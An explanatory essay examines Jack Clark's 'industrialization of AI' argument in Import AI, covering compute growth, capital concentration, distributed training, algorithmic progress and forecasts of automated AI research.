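# Jack Clark's "industrialization of AI" argument in Import AI

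## What does Jack Clark mean by the "industrialization of AI"?

Jack Clark uses the phrase "industrialization of AI" to describe artificial intelligence's shift from small-scale, craft-like research to large, organised and costly production. He has used it since 2018 in *Import AI*, the AI research newsletter he began in 2016. His early uses mostly concern benchmarks, datasets and software that make AI routine. By 2023 he was comparing AI developers to factories and oil refineries, and in 2026 he argued that the field advances mainly by scaling and engineering.

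Clark began as a technology journalist, covering distributed systems for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg. He was, by his own account, the only reporter in the world on either beat. He then joined OpenAI in a job that he told his readers "basically entails explaining AI to the world". He kept writing the newsletter in his spare time and later became OpenAI's policy director. He left in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as he announced in *Import AI 251* the following May. He has therefore written about industrialization from inside two of the companies doing it, which is relevant to weighing his argument but doesn't settle whether he is right.

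A typical issue of Import AI summarises a handful of papers, with a short comment on each under the words "Why this matters", and ends with a piece of science fiction. Clark usually uses the phrase "industrialization of AI" in one of those comments and discusses it for only a sentence or two, so readers have to piece the argument together from separate comments.

### Compute, scaling laws and the bitter lesson

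Compute is the processing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, using specialised chips to do the arithmetic. When Datamation interviewed Clark about the AI Index, an annual Stanford report on the field, he called the growth in compute "bloody strange". The Index had found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year.

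A scaling law is a measured pattern that predicts a model's performance from its size, data and compute. The best-known early example is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. They trained language models (systems that learn to predict the next piece of a text) at many sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as compute rose, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute cut the error by only about 11%, but the curve held over several orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate how well a bigger model would perform before paying to train it.

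The "bitter lesson" comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Looking back over seventy years of AI, Sutton saw that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then more general methods that could use more compute overtook those programs, which was bitter for the people whose understanding turned out not to matter much. In chess, for instance, massive search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game.

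Neither idea implies that insight is unnecessary. Kaplan and colleagues took most of their measurements on the transformer, a network design invented in 2017, and Sutton's general methods also had to be invented.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that AI is industrializing could mean at least three things, and naming them first will help in reading Clark's texts.

- **The maturity claim:** tools and working practices have become standard enough that ordinary engineers can use them, and deployment follows.
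- **The capital claim:** building the best systems takes heavy spending on machines and data before a developer has anything to sell.
- **The inputs claim:** progress depends more on compute, data and engineering effort than on new insight.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Web development, for example, has very mature tools but needs little capital, while drug discovery needs a great deal of capital and still depends on scientific insight. Evidence for one claim therefore isn't automatically evidence for the others, and the word "industrialization" makes it easy to confuse them.

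### From phone benchmarks to issue 182

Clark used industrial metaphors in the newsletter almost from the start. In the headline of *Import AI* issue 10, he called data "the new (expensive) coal". The phrase "industrialization of AI" came two years later, in October 2018, when Clark (2018) covered AI Benchmark in *Import AI 115*. Researchers from ETH Zurich, Google, Qualcomm, Huawei and other firms had run this set of nine tests on more than 10,000 Android phones. The tests timed standard neural networks at jobs such as recognising faces and sharpening blurred photographs, then combined the results into one score. A Huawei phone with a dedicated AI chip scored 6,519, and the runner-up scored 2,053. Clark called the benchmark "another sign of the industrialization of AI" because "new benchmarks create standards and standards spur markets".

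That is only the maturity claim. The same issue contains some evidence that Clark did not hold the inputs claim in a strong form at the time. Responding to an article by Adnan Darwiche, a UCLA computer scientist who doubted that deep learning would scale to real intelligence, Clark wrote that no technically sophisticated person he had met believed that deep learning simply was the future of AI. Capital does appear in issue 115, but in the fictional closing story, where investigators find a web of companies with no employees and a ratio of capital to people well above an oil company's.

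By late 2019, Clark was discussing capital outside the stories. In *Import AI 171*, he covered a proposal from the directors of Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute that the US government spend $12 billion a year on AI for at least a decade. An official estimate put federal spending on non-defence AI at about $1 billion. Clark commented that the industrialization of AI "demands capital", as industrialization had in the 18th and 19th centuries. In the same issue, he used the word in a quite different sense when discussing a study that classified the common faults in deep learning software. The researchers had examined hundreds of programmers' forum threads and code changes, and interviewed 20 practitioners. Clark likened such work to Taylorism, the early 20th-century practice of breaking factory work into documented, repeatable steps. He was therefore already using "industrialization" for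 two of the three claims before 2020.

*Import AI* 182, published on 27 January 2020, used the phrase "industrialization of AI" in its title and discussed it in a short essay. Clark was responding to chief executives and PR agencies who called AI a "fourth industrial revolution". They meant that the technology was powerful, but Clark remarked that they did not seem to mean the inequality and shifts of power that industrial revolutions also bring. He defined the industrialization of AI as a change from "an artisanal, craftsperson-based profession to a repeatable, professional-based profession". He named its two ingredients as better tooling and "growing investment in the capital-intensive inputs to AI", meaning data and compute.

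Clark's evidence is stronger for the tooling half of his argument than for the capital half. Deep learning frameworks, the software people use to write and train neural networks, had gone from projects built by individuals and graduate students at universities (Theano, Lasagne) to systems developed by industry (TensorFlow, PyTorch). For the capital half, he pointed to rising investment without giving a figure, although he could have cited the Index's compute numbers. He expected AI's consequences to be at least as large as those of the first industrialization, which produced the Luddites, populist anger and a consolidation of political power among the owners of capital. He asked who would win and who would lose, but did not answer.

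The essay describes data and compute as things the field increasingly has to buy, but it doesn't suggest that ideas matter less than these inputs. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws the same month, but issue 182 doesn't mention them.

Clark's idea was already used loosely in other items in the issue. He applied the word to Space-Eye, a European project to find refugee boats in satellite photographs, because industrialization had produced open datasets and open vision techniques that a small humanitarian group could use. The idea also appears in the lead item, though the word does not. The Stanford team behind DAWNBench, a contest that measured the speed and cost of AI systems, was retiring it in favour of MLPerf, a joint benchmark from industry and universities.

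### Hairstyles, faces and video in 2021

Clark began using the phrase regularly in 2021. In *Import AI 237*, published on 22 February, he called K-Hairstyle, a Korean dataset of hairstyles, a symptom of industrialization. It holds about 256,000 high-resolution photographs, with labels for 31 hair attributes and an outline that separates hair from skin. Its makers had standardised data for one narrow commercial use, and Clark took such specialisation as a sign that computer vision had reached the stage where people "gather specific datasets and try to make some money".

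Clark also inferred, more boldly, that if the makers were willing to release the data, then data was probably no longer the strategic asset, and the advantage lay with whoever had the computing infrastructure to train on it. The idea is interesting, but the evidence is thin. Clark himself noted that the dataset wasn't yet public, and people give away valuable things for many reasons. The point is also about competition between firms, so it belongs to the capital claim.

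Issue 237 has a second use of the phrase that fits better. Researchers at Berkeley and Duke had built TeraPipe, a method for spreading the training of a large language model over many machines so that fewer sit idle. On 48 rented Amazon machines, it trained a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter system, five times faster than the best comparable method. To Clark, this meant that researchers had begun to think about "the proverbial machines that build the AI machines". The work scaled up the production process itself, which is only worthwhile when training runs are expensive, so tooling and capital do belong together here.

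Clark's clearest definition after issue 182 came on 31 May, in the issue that announced Anthropic. A team from Alibaba and several universities had worked out how to train face recognition more efficiently on between 10 million and 100 million distinct identities. Clark cited issue 182 and explained that, as AI moves from research into the world, people invest "vast amounts of brain and compute power into perfecting the tooling". This definition counts human ingenuity, as well as computing power, among the things industry invests in heavily. The team changed the structure of the network to increase the number of people one system can tell apart, and Clark concluded that Alibaba wanted to deploy recognition at that scale. The paper makes this plausible, though it describes a training method rather than a deployment.

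A different item in issue 251 comes closest to the inputs claim, though it doesn't use the word "industrialization". DeepMind had taught simulated humanoids to play two-a-side football, using 128 servers to run the players' networks and 4,096 processor workers to simulate the matches. Clark saw this as a convincing example of how "simple ML approaches can, given sufficient data and ..." produce rich behaviour. "Simple" is debatable, because by his own description the project combined imitation learning, self-play and population-based training (in which many agents learn side by side), and each had taken years of research.

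Clark made the maturity claim most plainly in *Import AI 262*, published on 16 August, whose headline included the phrase "the industrialization of computer vision". He was writing about AutoVideo, a toolkit from Rice University and Texas A&M for recognising actions in video, such as a person running or a car parking. It packaged seven existing algorithms so that a user could assemble a working system in a few lines of code. The toolkit added no new capability, and Clark found it interesting for that reason, because it showed one-off systems giving way to standard parts that engineers could fit into other systems. He predicted that the technology would get cheaper and more available.

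### The AI Index and after

Clark also used the term in the AI Index, which he co-directed with Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. The AI Index (2021) listed "the industrialization of computer vision" among its highlights, five months before issue 262 used the same words. It gave three signs: scores on some of the largest benchmarks were flattening, companies were spending more and more on compute to train vision systems faster, and technologies for deployed products, such as object detection in video frames, were maturing quickly. The Index treated the flattening as a reason to find harder tests, which may well be right, but on those benchmarks extra spending was improving training speed more than accuracy, so more inputs did not simply mean more progress.

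In a signed passage of the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), Clark and Perrault wrote of the "globalization and industrialization of AI". They meant that more countries were developing, deploying and regulating AI, which resulted in more systems and lower prices. Stanford HAI's *The 2022 AI Index* (2022), an announcement Clark co-wrote, used the phrase in its title and quoted him calling AI "a mature technology".

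According to the 2022 report, the cost of training an image classifier had fallen by 63.6% since 2018. In a year, private investment had roughly doubled to about $93.5 billion and funding rounds of $500 million or more had risen from 4 to 15, while the number of newly funded companies had fallen from 762 to 746. Costs can fall while investment becomes more concentrated if a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper but competition for the best one draws more money into fewer companies. "Industrialization" covers both trends, so readers of the newsletter have to check which one Clark means each time.

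In March 2022, Clark used the idea of industrialization to describe concentration. He reported in *Import AI 288* that Chinese universities, companies and a state-backed institute had together trained a model of 1.93 trillion parameters on a domestic supercomputer. "AI is industrializing," he wrote, but in the West a tiny number of private companies knew how to train models at that scale, and universities risked becoming irrelevant to that work. This extended his claim about capital to include skill as well as money.

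The claim about inputs appears alongside the industrial language in July 2022, in *AI progress* (2022), a set of slides for a National Academies committee on automation and the US workforce. The slides name no author, but they are almost certainly Clark's, since the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) lists him among that day's three speakers. One slide has the heading "Why are we here?" and gives the scaling laws paper as the answer. The next has the same heading and a different answer, in capitals, that "artisanal science moves to industrial process". The slides present these answers side by side without an argument, and they leave open how much of the past decade's progress the scaling laws account for. Clark didn't address that at length until issue 455, in 2026.

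Clark has also applied the word "industrialization" beyond the making of AI. In January 2026, *Import AI 442* described the "industrialization of cyber espionage" (Clark, 2026), following the security researcher Sean Heelan. Heelan expects a group's hacking capacity to depend on how much AI output it can generate and no longer on how many hackers it employs.

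## Why does Clark compare AI developers to factories and oil refineries?

Clark made both comparisons in the same issue of Import AI, in March 2023. The factory comparison is about the up-front cost of machinery, while the oil refinery comparison is mainly about how few companies own the machinery and how many people come to depend on those companies. Both are part of the capital claim, but evidence can undermine one without undermining the other.

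Clark compared AI developers to factories in *Import AI 321*, after the startup Adept announced that it had raised $350 million. Adept trained models to operate software from written requests (to work through a spreadsheet, say), and had launched with $65 million just under a year earlier. Clark concluded that such companies "deal in software" but are closer to "capital-intensive factory businesses" than to SaaS companies, which rent out software by subscription. One funding round isn't much evidence for this, and Adept planned to spend the money on launching products and hiring as well as on training, so the amount raised isn't a measure of what its models cost.

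Clark doesn't spell out the economics behind the comparison, but they are fairly simple. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train. That is $1,000 per subscriber with 100,000 subscribers, and $10 with 10 million. The developer with the most customers can therefore charge the least or invest the most in its next model, which pushes the industry towards a few large owners. Ordinary software has a milder version of this pattern, because companies also have to pay programmers before the first sale. But a model also costs money each time someone uses it. Copying the model is nearly free, while each answer takes up chips and electricity, much as a refinery needs more crude oil for every barrel it sells.

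The refinery comparison appears in the same issue's item on GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced that week. Clark thought people should see the model as a refinery belonging to one of the "ancient vast oil corporations" at the dawn of the oil era. OpenAI kept the model's weights (its trained parameters) private and sold controlled access, so everyone who built on GPT-4 depended on one private supplier. He expected a backlash like the one that brought antitrust action against the oil companies. Clark couldn't base the comparison on cost figures because OpenAI had disclosed neither the data nor the compute behind the model.

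### A refinery that can be copied

The comparison to factories and refineries applies to the facilities that make a model but not to the model itself, which is a file that people can copy far faster than they could a refinery. In *Import AI 473*, Clark covered a research agenda on slowing AI development that draws a basic distinction between resources that can be copied and those that can't. It classes compute and researchers' time as "rival goods", since one user's share is lost to the others. People can copy weights and training algorithms cheaply, which makes them correspondingly hard to control.

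The best early example had already appeared in Issue 321. Researchers at Stanford took LLaMA, a model whose weights had leaked from Facebook, and trained it further on example answers generated by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The answers cost about $500 and the extra training about $100. In blind comparisons with text-davinci-003, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 and lost 89, although it had 7 billion parameters and text-davinci-003 had 175 billion.

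Clark was right to be cautious when he wrote that Alpaca "superficially" seemed close to GPT-3, because 179 comparisons on one set of instructions can't show that two models are equally capable. The $600 covers only the imitation, not what Facebook had spent on LLaMA or OpenAI on text-davinci-003. Alpaca therefore does little to change the claim about cost at the frontier, but it weakens the claim about concentration, since a small group could get something like last year's expensive model almost at once. It also makes the factory a riskier business, because an owner who can't stop cheap copies may never recover the cost of the plant. Drug companies would have the same problem without patents. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models, though Clark pointed out that criminals would hardly care.

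Imitation also has limits. In February 2025, *Import AI* 400 covered scaling laws for distillation, which means training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. The researchers found that a better teacher helps only until the student lacks the capacity to follow it. Clark compared this to a five-year-old who might learn something from a high school maths teacher but would only be confused by a postgraduate tutor. A small copy of a frontier model is therefore likely to lack some of the abilities that made the original worth paying for.

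Cheap models can now handle many everyday queries. In *Import AI 435*, Clark reported on research from Stanford and Together AI, which found that models people can run on their own computers accurately answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries, up from about 23% in 2023. The test left out long exchanges, where large models probably have a bigger advantage. Developers also had to pay to train the small models before giving them away.

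### Who has the chips

Issue 321 cites figures from James Phillips, a former science adviser to the UK prime minister, who wanted Britain to build public computing to rival the private labs. Phillips wrote that OpenAI was training GPT-4 and its successors on tens of thousands of top-specification chips for months, while the UK public sector had fewer than 1,000 for all fields of science. He put the ratio at at least 25 to 1, which implies about 25,000 chips for a single model.

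The 25,000 figure is an estimate because OpenAI has not disclosed its compute. If the run used 20,000 chips, the minimum ratio would fall to 20. The practical gap was probably wider than the ratio, because no single British project could have used all of the shared chips. However, Phillips was comparing a company with the British state rather than the whole country, so his count excludes the Google machines that London-based DeepMind trains on.

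By November 2025, Clark was making a similar comparison with the US government. He called Meta's NCCLX, software that lets more than 100,000 chips exchange data during a training run, "a technosignature of industrial scale AI". The largest run he could attribute to the US government had used a few thousand chips. The government's biggest supercomputer, El Capitan, has about 43,000, which is within a factor of three of Meta's clusters, but the government had not devoted a machine of that size to one large AI model. Money explains only part of such a gap, and priorities and skilled staff presumably explain much of the rest.

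The US government has since begun to link its machines. In *Import AI 476*, Clark described a project in autumn 2026 that adapted an existing 7-billion-parameter model to chemistry, using about 1,700 chips across three national laboratories. He judged the scale about 100 times below the frontier and thought governments would need to link about 100,000 chips to come close to matching it.

A middle tier of developers now sits between the governments and the leading labs, and joining it takes more computing power than it used to. Huawei trained its 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips, as *Import AI* 409 reported in April 2025. Using its own chips mattered because US export controls restrict China's access to the best Western ones. It also loosened the industry's dependence on Nvidia, the main Western supplier. But Huawei was already an industrial giant, and its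 model was good without leading the field. Eighteen months later, the American startup Reflection trained a model on 6,144 newer Nvidia chips for four weeks and then on about 10,500 for four more. By Clark's account, the model still trailed the best open Chinese models.

In *Import AI 439*, published in January 2026, Clark (2026) counted about five companies with enough compute to train a competitive model in any six-month period, and thought there might be ten in coming years. No university or government was among them. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of all AI compute, though their share is rising. Training stays concentrated only at the largest scale, which keeps growing, while the number of models trained at any fixed scale rises quickly. The first model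 in Epoch AI's records to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training appeared in February 2025, and on current trends the institute expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Money and electricity

Adept's $350 million now looks small by comparison. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, and were projected to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Those totals include some spending unrelated to AI. Chip sales are a more direct measure, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year.

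Small companies have been making plans on the same scale. On 24 November 2025, *Import AI 436* (Clark, 2025) covered Luma AI, a startup that makes image and video models. Luma had raised $900 million and planned a 2-gigawatt computing cluster in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. A large gas-fired power station produces 1 to 2 gigawatts. Another little-known startup, Poolside, had announced a 2-gigawatt campus that autumn.

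Clark took these plans as a sign of how much frontier AI demands, and also of a "somewhat frothy market". The second reading deserves some weight. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the cost of a gigawatt-scale site at about $30 billion. At that rate, Luma's cluster would cost about $60 billion, and the $900 million would cover 1.5% of it. Luma expected to finish building in 2028 or 2029, so the announcement is better evidence of what investors would consider than of what anyone had built.

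Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called AI a "massive industrial process" in which each new model needs a giant new cluster, then new power plants and eventually new chip factories. Clark mostly comments on deals and papers as they appear, whereas Aschenbrenner extrapolated from trends. He expected AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, and spending so far has been in line with that forecast. For 2030 he projected a single training cluster that would cost over $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects a much smaller cluster for the same year, with two million chips, a cost of $200 billion and a power draw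 of 9 gigawatts, which is still the output of several large power stations.

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that electricity use by all data centres will double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. A 2-gigawatt site at full load uses 17.5 terawatt-hours a year, so the whole increase equals the use of nearly 30 such sites.

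The burden varies widely by country. Thirty gigawatts of AI demand would take about 25% of Japan's power generation, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. By the same arithmetic, one site like Luma's would take about 6% of Britain's.

Developers seem to care most about getting power quickly. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the factors behind data-centre decisions and finds that "time to power" matters most, although policy discussions tend to focus on energy prices and tax breaks. In a speech to an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026, Clark described data-centre capacity as concentrated in the United States, China and increasingly the Middle East. The need for quick power may help explain this pattern.

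### Training without one big data centre

Distributed training is the most serious challenge to Clark's comparison with refineries, and he has followed it for years. It means training one model on computers in several places, over ordinary networks. Machines in a data centre normally share their corrections to the model after every batch of data. Doing this over a home connection would take 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. Developers therefore reduce how much the machines share. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before it shares anything, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with a small loss of performance. Other methods compress the corrections or send only the largest.

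In issue 439, Clark reported on an Epoch AI study that drew on more than 100 papers about distributed training. The compute used in distributed training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs was growing about 5-fold a year. But the largest distributed runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models.

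If both rates hold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year. The catch-up time *t* in years then satisfies 4^*t* = 1,000, which gives almost exactly five years from the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates five and a half, and the difference is probably rounding. If growth were 10-fold a year instead of 20-fold, the gap would only halve annually and take ten years to close. Even with equal compute, performance falls as the number of sites rises. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralised one, which would add more than a year.

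The growth probably can't last that long. Epoch AI looked at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, and at the Bitcoin network to see how much hardware a decentralised effort can gather. It concluded that distributed runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold, and that the present pace could continue for three to six years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes under three years. By then the frontier would have grown almost 100-fold and would still be about 20 times ahead.

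Growth in distributed training appears to have slowed since then. In April 2025 Clark correctly predicted a distributed run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December, and Covenant-72B was in training by then. About 20 participants with eight chips each trained it. In March 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 449* that it scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.7 for LLaMA 2, which Facebook released in 2023. He noted that frontier runs use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, against Covenant's 160 or so. That autumn, in issue 480, he still named Covenant's model as the largest trained this way. Parameter count isn't the same as compute, but 20-fold annual growth should have produced a larger model by then.

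Distributed training does little to weaken the claim about cost. It divides the cost among many owners but raises the total, because it needs more compute for the same performance. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about 1.5 times as much with eight sites, and more as sites are added. Distributed training could reduce concentration by giving groups without a data centre a capable model of their own, but so far only well behind the frontier. Clark thinks it may never match the leading runs. The leading companies can also use it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a large developer could spread one run over several grid regions, each with a few hundred megawatts to spare. The developer would no longer need one very large site, but ownership would stay the same.

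Issue 478, from October 2026, has better evidence against the claim about cost. One researcher at the startup Mirendil, working with AI tools, had trained a model of between 100 and 500 billion parameters in three and a half months. The compute cost less than $10 million, including experiments, and the model beat several well-known open models, though not the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3. Clark estimated that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. So a company can now get fairly close to the open frontier for a small fraction of what Adept raised. But Mirendil's most visible saving was on staff, and one researcher using millions of dollars' worth of compute is, if anything, a more capital-intensive operation than the larger team would have been. Mirendil was already training two larger models.

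## Does AI advance through inputs or through ideas?

Clark makes his fullest case that AI advances mostly through inputs in *Import AI 455*, a single-essay issue published on 4 May 2026. Later evidence supports his picture of AI research as long, expensive and mostly routine work. But it also suggests that better methods have recently added more to AI's abilities than bigger training runs have.

Clark's main subject in the essay was automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build their successors. How the field advances matters because an AI system that can't produce radical ideas could still replace the people who build it if their work seldom requires such ideas. Clark asked whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity, which overturned the accepted picture of space and time, or like building with Lego, one brick at a time. He thinks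 it is mostly like building with Lego.

Clark starts by describing a loop in which researchers take a system that works and scale up some aspect of it, such as its data or compute. They see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale the system again. Much other research consists of rerunning known experiments with different settings, and software can already choose some of those settings. Ideas that change the whole field arrive "every so often". Clark's examples are the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, which saves compute by using only part of a network for each piece of input. He quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is "1% inspiration and 99% perspiration". If AI can supply the perspiration, he concludes, it can probably advance itself without being very creative, though more slowly than if it had new insights.

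Edison's percentages describe effort, though, and Clark's argument depends on a claim about results. Researchers could spend 99% of their time on routine work and still make half of their progress in the other 1%. The essay doesn't measure how much each kind of work has contributed.

### How much of the work can AI do?

Clark relies on benchmarks to show that AI can do the routine part. He admits that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. One of his measures comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

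| Test | What it measures | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fixing real problems that users reported in software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| METR time horizon | Length of task, in a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time | About 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproducing a paper's results from its code | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
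| MLE-Bench | Building machine learning systems for 75 past competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | Making the code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

The training-speed result is striking because a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. But the model being trained is small and runs on ordinary processors, and an AI system can check after each change whether the code has become faster. Clark adds a similar caveat about kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic on chips. The near-perfect score on SWE-Bench is probably weaker evidence about research than it seems. The projects are public, so a model may have seen some of the fixes in training, and someone had already found and described every problem.

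PostTrainBench is closer to what AI companies do. An AI agent receives a small open model in its raw form and must train it further to score as high as possible on one benchmark. The best agents averaged 25% to 28% across four such models and seven benchmarks, while the versions released by the models' developers averaged 51%. The agents had an easier target in one respect, because each run aimed at a single benchmark while the developers wanted a model that was good at many things. But the developers probably had far more time and compute.

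In all of these tests, a person chose the goal and decided how to score it. Clark acknowledges this gap. He thinks AI can automate much of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety", but he isn't sure how much of AI research it can automate. When he wrote, he had little evidence that AI could be creative. In one project, mathematicians used a Gemini model on around 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians found one of them mathematically interesting. AI has since gone much further in mathematics, so that part of the essay is out of date. But this progress doesn't necessarily carry over to AI research, because mathematicians can often check a proof without running experiments, while testing a new training method requires expensive ones.

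### A forecast that depends on creativity

Clark estimated about a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help. He gave a 30% chance for 2027. If he meant by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening in 2028, given that it hasn't happened earlier, is 30/70, or about 43%.

Clark hesitates to forecast automated AI research for 2027 because he thinks the work needs some "creativity and heterodox insights", which AI had not yet shown in a major way. This is in tension with his Lego argument, in which AI doesn't need much creativity to automate its own development. The two claims are partly compatible, because a system without original ideas might train a successor by repeating the known recipe at a larger scale, then get stuck on a problem that no known fix solves. But the forecast then depends on models becoming more creative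 as they grow. Clark expects this if scaling trends continue, but his benchmarks barely measure it. He adds that if automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has some fundamental deficiency, and people will have to invent a way past it.

### What better methods have contributed

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same performance takes less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At the rate of Moore's law, hardware would have improved only 11-fold over the same period.

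More recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. It estimates that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. This compounds to 216-fold over three years, so a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take fewer than 5 × 10^23. The compute in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. On these figures, methods and training compute have contributed roughly equally.

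Kaplan (2026) wrote in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, so he is unlikely to underrate scale. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a level another developer had passed in February 2025.

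The claim covers only most of the year's Claude models, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic may also be unusual. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Still, if a developer can lead the field without the largest training runs, the size of its runs can't be the main reason for its progress.

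There is other evidence that a change of method can speed up the whole field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, drove the acceleration.

### Where the methods come from

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with what he says about training runs, because a company needs compute for experiments as well as for the final run. A cheap final run may depend on thousands of earlier trials, most of them unsuccessful.

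Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as whatever improvement extra compute doesn't explain. That can include a brilliant new design, but also cleaner data or a setting found by trying a hundred others, so algorithmic progress shouldn't be confused with individual insight. When the researchers Clark describes scale up a system, watch it break and repair it, the repair may well count as algorithmic progress in Kaplan's sense. Clark would call the same work engineering, so some of their apparent disagreement is about terminology.

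Some methods also yield large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design, which might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A group with little computing power could test such an idea, see almost no benefit and drop it.

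Scale dependence also makes it harder to separate inputs from ideas. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, the new methods match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the apparent gain came from the larger scale. Davidson thinks this bias is small if companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do. It is probably larger in estimates that span several years of rapidly growing compute.

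### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Clark had discussed the idea of AI speeding up its own development in *Import AI 406*, a year before issue 455. He covered a study from the research organisation Forethought about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing better hardware. He found automated research plausible because it happens in software, where experiments are quick and many can run at once. However, he mainly had in mind research within the "cone of progress" that the field already occupies.

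Whether progress would explode depends on a quantity that Davidson calls *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If AI systems do all the research, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research. When *r* is above 1, this extra research produces enough further gains for progress to accelerate. When *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new improvements grows faster than the research effort, and progress slows down.

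The claim that AI advances through inputs creates a problem for Clark's forecast of automated research. He expects AI to automate research because so much of the work is routine. If progress comes from running experiments on ever more compute, a company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have the same number of chips for them to use.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, worked through a simple model of this problem. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula puts their increase in output at 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Research also needs compute, however, so Kwa used a rule suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

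research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the speed. By the same rule, a hundred times the labour would give only about 13 times the speed. These figures are rough. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and an eightfold increase in code probably means a smaller increase in useful code.

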